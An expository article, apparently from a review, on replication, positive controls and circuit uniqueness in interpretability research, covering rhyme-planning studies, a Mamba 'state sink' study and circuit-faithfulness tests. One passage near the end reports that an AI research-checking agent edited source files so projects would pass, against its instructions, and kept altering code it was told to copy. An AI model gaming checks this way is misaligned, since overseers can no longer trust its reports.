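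The single-position claim held in all seven combinations. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature from earlier experiments on Gemma and Llama. The effect was more than ten times the background level in 247 of them, and in all 247 it peaked at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Random features also tended to work best there, though far more weakly. The peak's location therefore mostly reflects how much easier it is to change the next word than a later one. The injected word became likely enough to change the text noticeably in only two of the seven combinations (probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85). In four others, its probability stayed below 1 in 100,000.

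The two claims about the newline did not hold. In the 444 pairs, no intervention at a newline raised the injected word above 3.3 times the background level. Features pointing to the rhyme were about as common at the newline as in the middle of a line. Jacopin writes that they were never more common at the newline, but the paper's table contains three small exceptions.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model little to plan, so Jacopin cut them at the newline and let the models write the whole last line. When he injected "around" at the newline in Gemma, it became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, but the injection usually didn't steer the rest of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's existing rhyme.

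By the registered measure, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme sound rose slightly with the intervention, from 21 to 38 out of 720. However, that measure included lines that began with "around" and repeated it at the end. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, 17 lines ended in the rhyme sound without the intervention and none did with it. Jacopin discloses that the recount was not registered, but both counts are far below the 70% reported for Haiku.

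### Patching the newline

All of these tests depended on transcoder features, so Jacopin ran one that did not. It used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. Jacopin copied the model's internal state at the newline from one poem into the other, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. If the newline held a plan for the rhyme, the fourth line should have ended with the other poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying ($p = 0.12$). Jacopin calculated that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

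This test removes the doubt about feature discovery, but only for Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rarely rhymed on poems of the required form. The test also lacks a positive control. Jacopin ran three controls that were not supposed to change the rhyme, and none did. He patched a poem with its own state, with a state from a poem that had the same rhyme, and at a position where the two poems did not yet differ. These controls help to show that the code works, and the main patch did slightly affect how lines began, but nothing in the experiment shows that a patch can change a rhyme. Patching the last word of the third line would have been a good positive control, because the model has to get the rhyme from that word.

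Errors in auxiliary assumptions can produce false positives too. With Jacopin's earlier code, three rhyme features in Gemma appeared active just before the rhyme, but the code read activations from the wrong point in each layer. At the correct point, all three features had activations of exactly zero.

### How much a null result should change a belief

A researcher can estimate how much a positive control is worth. Suppose she gives a 0.6 probability to the claim that a small model keeps a rhyme plan at the newline. If the claim is true and her instrument works, she has an 80% chance of detecting the plan. If the claim is false, a working instrument gives a false positive 5% of the time. There is also a 30% chance that the instrument does not transfer to the new model, in which case it always finds nothing. The probability of a null result is then

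$$P(\text{null} \mid \text{true}) = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.44,$$

$$P(\text{null} \mid \text{false}) = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.965.$$

By Bayes' rule, a null result lowers her belief to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.44}{0.6 \times 0.44 + 0.4 \times 0.965} \approx 0.41 .$$

If a positive control has shown that the instrument works, the 30% drops out and her belief falls much further:

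$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.95} = 0.24 .$$

More data cannot make up for a missing control. Even if she collects so many poems that a working instrument would certainly detect the plan, a null result lowers her belief only to 0.32. In the experiment where the models wrote the whole last line, Jacopin sampled 8,640 lines and could have ruled out an effect a tenth the size of the original, so most of the remaining doubt was about the features.

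The 30% is a guess and may be too low for Jacopin's transcoder experiments. Even with a larger transcoder and a more suitable search, Lindsey's team found planned-word features in only about half of their poems. If the instrument has a 50% chance of failing, a null result leaves the researcher's belief at 0.48. A control that only loosely resembles the target also removes less of the doubt. If it leaves a 10% chance that the instrument cannot detect the plan, her belief falls to 0.31 instead of 0.24.

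Jacopin's features passed a control of sorts, since two of the combinations could force the model to output a word right before the rhyme. This shows that the features can make the model output a word, but not that they can change a plan, which the experiment required.

### Whether the result is a boundary condition

Jacopin reads the results as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". They are certainly not a refutation, because the original evidence concerned Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin did not test.

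Calling these results a boundary condition claims more than the evidence supports. To locate a boundary, researchers need to find the mechanism on one side and fail to find it on the other using the same method. Jacopin estimates that the open models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku. They also come from other developers, and Jacopin used different transcoders and a different search for features. Any of these differences could explain the result. Jacopin limits the conclusion to "this scale" and "these transcoders", which combines a possible limit of the models with a possible limit of the tools used to study them. Elsewhere Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered", which fits the evidence better.

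"Boundary condition" was not among the registered outcomes. Under the registered plan, the verdict would be improvisation if the newline held no rhyme features and steering there did not change the ending. Both conditions were met, and an earlier version of the paper reported improvisation as a finding. Jacopin withdrew that claim after reviewers objected that the evidence was too weak. Replacing a registered verdict is usually a bad sign, but here Jacopin moved to a weaker claim and disclosed the change.

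### The positive result on Qwen3

Jacopin suggests that planning may appear only in larger models and cites Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) as reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3, but their results are more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They counted an internal representation as a plan only if it caused the later word and shaped the words leading up to it.

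The clearest evidence came from a task that requires looking only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Qwen3-14B usually produced "an", and suppressing its features for the upcoming word made "an" less likely.

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the earlier words in the line did not set up the new rhyme, since the models were no more likely to produce it after the line written under the intervention than after their original line. Hanna and Ameisen found that the models usually write most of the line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound from the earlier text near the end, which is closer to improvisation than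 to the planning reported in Haiku. A few features did seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

The switch in rhyme is weak evidence for a plan in any case. At the end of the first line, the model has just read the word it must rhyme with. Changing the sound stored there is similar to changing the word itself, so even a model that doesn't plan ahead would rhyme with the new sound.

Maar and colleagues drew the much stronger conclusion that implicit planning is a universal mechanism in models from 1 billion parameters up. They steered 23 open models towards different rhymes, choosing the layer and position that worked best for each pair of rhymes. A model could therefore count as planning even if steering worked only at the last word and not at the newline. They also found some preparation for the rhyme in every model. With the first line and the final word removed, the rest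 of the second line still led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. A short phrase just before the rhyme might be enough to produce this result, so it need not conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding.

The word "planning" can therefore describe similarities between models at different levels. Researchers can steer the rhyme in advance in many models, but the newline may play no part in most of them.

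### A test with a positive control

In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the newline directly in 14 models from three families. Like Jacopin, they replaced internal states with states from a poem with a different rhyme, a method that needs no transcoder. They also patched the last word of the first line, which provides the positive control Jacopin lacked. Their prompts already contained the first words of the second line, so the patch could not work merely by changing the next word. The table shows, for eight of the models, how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme when they patched every layer.

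| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between 67% and the other figures is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

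The result for Qwen3-0.6B is uninformative because even patching the last word did not change the rhyme. The 1B Llama and the two smallest Gemma-3 models passed this control, but patching the newline did almost nothing in them. These models are close in size to Jacopin's, so Ma and Rui support Jacopin's negative result on small models better than Jacopin's own patching does.

The newline has a strong effect in a Gemma with 27 billion parameters and almost none in a Llama with 70 billion, so size alone does not explain where it matters. The best candidate for a boundary lies within the Gemma-3 family, where the same test gives 0% at 12 billion parameters and 67% at 27 billion. But there is only one trained network of each size, and another 12B network might behave differently. Tokenization could also play a part, because Gemma treats a comma and the following newline as two tokens, whereas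 Qwen and Llama merge them. It can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma models also treat them as two tokens.

The Gemma-3-27B result also makes it unlikely that the original finding was specific to Claude or to Anthropic's transcoder. Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Passing the other poem's rhyme through those five heads alone changed the ending in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer.

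Using probes, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3-27B turned out to use that information. A replication that used only probes would therefore have reached a different conclusion.

### The objection that a claim can always retreat

A critic may object that any failed replication can be explained away as a limit of scope. Someone could claim that language models plan their rhymes at the newline, then restrict the claim to large models after Jacopin's results, and to large models other than Llama and Qwen after Ma and Rui's. In the end the claim might cover only Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the half of the poems where the features turned up, and no outsider could test it. None of these steps is illogical, and each new version fits all the data so far. But if authors can always narrow a claim like this, a failed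 replication never forces them to give it up.

The best reply is that researchers should state the scope of a claim, and the results that would make them give it up, before anyone runs the test. For the rhyme claim, a researcher could have registered the following:

- *Scope*: the claim covers open models with more than 20 billion parameters.
- *Entry condition*: patching the last word must change the rhyme in at least 50% of lines.
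- *Prediction*: patching the newline changes it in at least 30%.
- *Disqualifying result*: if the newline figure is below 10% in two or more eligible models, the researcher withdraws the claim about large models in general.

Ma and Rui tested three models of that size. All three would have met the entry condition, and the newline figures were 67%, 1% and 2%, so the claim would have failed. These thresholds are easy to choose once the results are known, so the example shows only how such a statement works. Someone who had made the original claim could still propose that large Gemma models plan at the newline, but that would be a new claim and would need its own test, for instance on Gemma-4-31B.

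A researcher could avoid a failed replication by stating a very narrow scope, such as one model and one set of prompts. That is honest, but it gives readers no reason to expect the mechanism anywhere else, and the title and abstract should not imply that it generalizes.

Researchers also cannot foresee every condition that matters, as Feest's example of the Mozart effect showed. A limit discovered after a failure may well be real, but it remains exploratory until it passes a test on new data. Jacopin proposes searching for the smallest model in which the whole Haiku result replicates, including the features at the newline. This search would be such a test if the plan named the expected size range and the result that would rule it out.

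How the original paper should be treated depends partly on what one thinks papers are for. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe two deliberately exaggerated attitudes. Someone who sees the literature as a "Book of Truths" wants claims that fail to replicate corrected or retracted, while someone who sees it as a "Book of Conversations" expects some results not to replicate and cares more that papers accurately record what their authors did. They warn of trouble when authors write with the second attitude and journalists read with the first.

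On either view, the results from open models give no reason to correct the claim about Haiku, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that language models in general plan their rhymes at the newline. The table lists the conclusions that different results permit, assuming the researcher fixed the scope and criteria in advance.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The model fails the entry condition or the positive control | None about the claim |
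| No effect, and no positive control | "Not recovered"; a modest loss of confidence |
| No clear effect, control passed, but the interval includes effects that would matter | Inconclusive |
| No effect, control passed, narrow interval, model outside the stated scope | The original claim stands, and there is evidence against extending it to this model |
| The same, and the same method finds the effect in other models | A boundary condition, if the models differ in only one relevant respect; otherwise an unexplained difference |
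| No effect, control passed, narrow interval, model inside the stated scope | Refutation of a claim about all such models; evidence against a claim about most of them |
| The behaviour recurs but depends on another component or position | The claim about the behaviour extends to this model, and the claim about the mechanism does not |
| No effect in new data from the original model, control passed, narrow interval | Doubt about the original finding itself |
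| The effect recurs and meets the criteria | The mechanism is not specific to the first model |

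## Errors that survive both safeguards

A claim about a mechanism can pass its pre-registered test, replicate in a second model family and still be wrong. Both safeguards test the claim's predictions, and a mistaken account may make the same predictions as the correct one. Suppose a researcher claims that a group of attention heads performs a computation, and predicts that removing them will damage the model. The prediction will also come true if the heads do something else that the model needs, or if removing several other groups would do just as much damage.

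*A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, the 2026 Mamba preprint mentioned earlier for its choice of cells, is a useful example because Yuhang Jiang and Bowen Zhang registered their main experiment and then found the problem themselves.

### The state sink in Mamba

Many transformers attend to the first token of a text far more than its content would justify, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Mamba has no attention, but it shows a similar pattern. The gate that sets how strongly each token writes into the model's running state opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. Jiang and Zhang call this the *state sink*.

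In the first version of Mamba, each of a layer's thousands of channels has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, which are not attention heads, and gives each head a single gate. Jiang and Zhang's probe measured how much wider each gate opened at boundary tokens than at other tokens, and selected the heads that passed a fixed threshold only for the start marker. In a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads, about 5% of the total, met this criterion. A reader could naturally call these heads the circuit that handles the start of a text.

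The registered grid combined four models, six interventions, seven choices of heads or channels, six choices of layers, four tasks and three seeds, for a total of 12,096 cells. Jiang and Zhang evaluated 6,048 of them because the plan postponed two of the tasks. They measured damage as the rise in the model's loss in nats, where a rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Removing the 254 heads raised the loss on the first eight tokens of a text by 1.84 nats more than removing random heads did, which means the correct token's probability fell by a further factor of about six on average.

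One registered prediction failed badly. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four other measures of the sink would largely agree with their probe. They scored agreement by the Jaccard index, which is the number of units identified by both the measure and the probe divided by the number identified by either. They predicted values above 0.4 but found 0.07 to 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. For two sets of equal size, 0.4 means that they share 57% of their units, and 0.15 means that they share 26%. An appendix gives even lower values, 0.03 to 0.07, for one measure on Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang reported the failure and kept their own probe as the definition of the sink.

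Another registered prediction, that two of these measures would have a correlation below −0.3, held in only two of seven models.

The main effect of removing the heads held up on other text. The main grid used Wikipedia articles. A test of the same heads on a sample of the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books and code, gave an effect of 2.26 nats in the large model. This does not show that the probe would have picked the same heads from the Pile. Three other findings from the Wikipedia text, including the newline symmetry mentioned earlier, did not recur on the Pile.

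They then added a comparison with four Pythia transformers, recording it in a dated amendment before they ran it. Removing the attention heads that gave more than 10% of their attention, on average, to the start marker raised the loss by 0.6 to 2.2 nats more than removing random heads. Another amendment added a task of retrieving a fact hidden in a long text. The large Mamba-2 succeeded in all 30 trials when intact, in none without the 254 heads, and in all 30 without 254 random heads.

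### The controls that changed the interpretation

Jiang and Zhang added further controls while revising the paper, so these were not pre-registered. In the most important one, they chose a rival set of 254 heads using a different rule, based on how strongly the heads activated. The two sets shared 13 heads, about as many as two random sets of that size would. Removing the rival set did at least as much damage as removing the original one.

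They also removed the shared heads and the remainders separately. The table shows how much more damage, in nats, each removal caused than removing the same number of random heads.

| Heads removed | 1.3B, text start | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, text start | 2.7B, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Rival set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only (11 or 13) | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
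| Original set without them | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Rival set without them | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The effect clearly does not arise only in the original set, since in every column of the table some group of unshared heads also does damage. But the table does not show two complete, separate circuits for the same job. At the start of a text in the larger model, the 241 unshared rival heads do no more damage than random heads. In the smaller model, the original set's unshared heads do less damage than random heads. The only case where both groups of unshared heads do damage is newlines in the larger model, and the original group's effect there was nearly five times as large on Wikipedia as on the Pile.

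A second unregistered control changed the interpretation even more. It showed that the two Mamba-2 models depend on the heads, but hardly on the property the probe had used to pick them, which was how their gates respond to boundary tokens. When Jiang and Zhang disabled the gates' response to the input and left the rest of each head working, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. When they removed the heads' output altogether, the loss rose by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

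The other late controls had less effect. Many heads respond to both start markers and newlines, and the similarity of the two responses (a cosine of about 0.9) had seemed to show that these heads form a distinct group. After a reviewer objected that this was circular, Jiang and Zhang found that random heads at similar depths reached 0.82 to 0.86, which weakened a supporting argument. Varying the probe's threshold did not overturn the main result for the larger model.

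The registered grid could not have revealed any of this, because it compared the probe's heads with random heads or with others from the same probe. A random control shows that the chosen heads matter more than typical ones, but not that no others matter as much. The problem can be written in terms of odds. Let $C$ be the claim that these heads are the circuit, and $R$ the rival claim that they are one of several important groups. After a successful test,

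$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{pass})}{P(R \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} .$$

If the test has a 95% chance of passing under either claim, its result does not change the relative odds of the two claims, and repeating the test on ten more model families would not change them either.

The failed prediction of agreement was an early warning because it showed that different measures pick different heads. The corrected interpretation needs its own registered test, since it is exploratory and Jiang and Zhang compared the remainders only on Wikipedia text. They point out that the check takes just two extra ablation runs, so a researcher could include a rival set of heads in the plan from the start.

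### Several circuits for one behaviour

Networks that behave the same way can have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that learned to track whether a sequence of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Xu makes the same point about model families, comparing "the circuit" for an ability to "the protein for vision", which differs between vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods.

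Alternatives also exist within a single network. In the single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested models on two-step questions. One required the model to go from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In the *Lion King* example, the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar". This kind of switch occurred on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never caused it. By most of the criteria discussed so far, the finding replicates in three families.

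Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer alone. In those cases, it would be wrong to say that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer, even though the intervention works. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores for the two answers and did not check that the model would write the other name. The pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

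In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how a false claim could pass its test in every model. To test whether models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In every model, the circuits for different frequencies contained different connections. A researcher who had pre-registered this difference as the test for separate mechanisms would have seen the claim pass in all five models, and again on a second task about grammatical agreement. But connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits.

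Swapping the circuits shows whether each can perform the other's function. To confirm that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations showed that different components carried out the two rules in six networks, and in those networks the tests did find a difference in function. The swap is worth running each time because the result varies. When Mahale tested the circuits that different analytic choices had produced in GPT-2 small, they were not interchangeable.

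### Artefacts of a shared instrument

A faulty instrument can give the same wrong result on two model families. In Zhu's study, for instance, the rounding error was nearly uniform on Qwen and may have helped the prediction of uniformity pass on Llama.

Another experiment by Yavuz produced an artefact that passed all the usual checks. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, which carried over to reworded questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons still cut the lead by 24%.

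These neurons showed no sign of carrying any information about Paris or Stockholm, although they appear to help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, the lead hardly changed. The activations are nearly the same on every question, typically around 2.5 with a variation of about 0.1. Later parts of the network depend on that constant, so setting it to zero disrupts them.

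Different artefacts require different controls:

- *Random directions or components* show whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. In Jacopin's study of rhyme, random features also worked best at the last token, so the position of the peak was not evidence about planning. Yavuz's 12 neurons passed this control.
- *Random weights* show whether a result depends on anything the network learned. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend running a method on random models, or on models with shuffled weights, and verifying that the result gets worse. A probe that does equally well on an untrained network is picking up the input or the architecture.
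- *A second method* shows whether the result depends on the form of the intervention. For Yavuz's neurons, this meant using activations from other questions instead of zeros.

A second method helps only if it does not share the first method's fault. For example, zeroing activations and replacing them with their average both substitute fixed values, and two probes fitted to the same labels will share any error in those labels. Researchers should therefore specify in the plan which fault the second method is meant to rule out.

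The second method can also show that a result is only partly an artefact. In the *Lion King* experiment, Yavuz replaced the activations with those from unrelated two-step questions, which typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead. Much of the original effect was therefore disruption. But the matching question also raised the score for "Simba", which suggests that the 12 neurons carry some relevant information.

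### Families that are not independent

Models from different developers may have learned from the same text. The second corpus in the Mamba study is a sample of the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, so the text was not new to Pythia. Jiang and Zhang also list training data among the differences between their models that they could not isolate. In the comparison described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that features matched almost as well between Pythia and Mamba as between two seeds of Pythia. Both models had the same training data, so the similarity could come from the data rather than from a general tendency of networks to learn those features.

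Two models are more closely connected when developers train one on the other's outputs, as with the DeepSeek model that Kumar and Najan counted as a second family. It is unclear how far such training passes on a mechanism as well as a behaviour.

A simple formula shows how much dependence can matter. If the results from any two families have correlation $\rho$, an average over $F$ families is as precise as an average over

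$$F_{\text{eff}} = \frac{F}{1 + (F-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five families count as 1.7, and no number of families counts as more than two. The true correlation is unknown, and it probably differs between mechanisms. Copying repeated text is useful for predicting almost any corpus, but a response to newlines may depend on how one collection formats its documents.

A direct way to check whether a replication depends on shared training data is to train small models of the same architecture on separate collections of text and see whether the mechanism appears in each. For large models, where this is too expensive, researchers can choose a second family with documented training data and report the known overlap, so that readers do not treat results from two related models as independent.

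### Tests on networks with known circuits

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism is already known. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with specified circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks and four published circuits from trained language models to examine the score researchers usually use to judge a circuit.

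This score is called *faithfulness*. The researcher keeps the circuit $S$, replaces the activations outside it, and measures how far the resulting output probabilities $p_S$ are from the full model's probabilities $p_M$:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \parallel p_S)\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Geng and colleagues built rivals of equal size by exchanging between one component and three quarters of a reference circuit. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher score also gave the better answers on 100 new prompts. On most tasks, this meant matching the full model's answers.

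The worse of two rival circuits often scored higher. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. Replacing them with zeros produced much more serious errors. In one InterpBench network, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and a rival, and on average it matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better one.

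Four automatic search methods had the same problem. On the trained language models, the worse of two discovered circuits scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with activations from other prompts. Most of these errors would matter little, since the circuits differed by only one or two points on average. Two other common scoring formulas also often gave the worse circuit a higher score.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to the replacement activations, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. This reversed the ranking for 96 pairs, and the reversals held on new prompts. However, the restored activations may supply information that the circuits could not compute themselves, so the method helps diagnose the fault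 but does not provide a better score.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that better answers do not prove the mechanism is right either. In their results for nine of the ten InterpBench networks, the circuits found by a search method called EAP-IG matched the full model's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit did. In the tenth, both always matched the full model. A researcher who chose the circuit with the highest agreement would therefore tend to reject the one that the network's builders had specified.

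In a network with a planted mechanism, the researcher can avoid this by comparing components directly, counting how many planted components the method found and how many others it added. A method that fails this test should not be trusted on a language model, and even one that passes may still fail there because planted mechanisms are simpler. Among the discovered circuits, wrong rankings were about half as common in the InterpBench networks (8.7%) as in the trained language models (18.0%).

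### Running the research again

Rerunning Jiang and Zhang's code would produce the same 254 heads, so it could not reveal a rival set of heads. Rerunning a paper's code can show that the code is broken, that files are missing, or that the paper doesn't mention some choices.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research. It reruns the code, compares the results with the report, and tries the findings on new data and a new model. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by human researchers. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, but some affected the conclusions. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it covered only the first 20 examples. The correlation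 on the full dataset was 0.72. Another report stated that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. Its overall agreement with the experts was above 80%, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. It needed under half an hour for most AI-generated projects and about an hour for human ones, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

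Only one expert assessed each project, and the experts co-wrote the paper, so nobody knows how often two independent experts would have agreed. Bai and colleagues also ran the agent three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. If each run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in three independent runs would be 14%, so some of the 51 extra failures may not be real. The experts did rate the agent's assessments highly.

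In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and monitored changes through version control. They report that it still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Its tests on new models could also be shallow, for example checking only whether early layers had a similar general role.

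Independent researchers can try a different method as well as rerun the original code. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, criticism and negative results that don't fit into papers. They also mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to produce open replications of work in interpretability and AI safety.

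Such a group would learn most if it didn't use the original instrument. For the state sink, it could receive the models and the claim, but not the list of heads or the probe, and register its own method for finding the heads before starting. It could then compare its set with the original 254 heads and remove those that appear in only one of the two sets.
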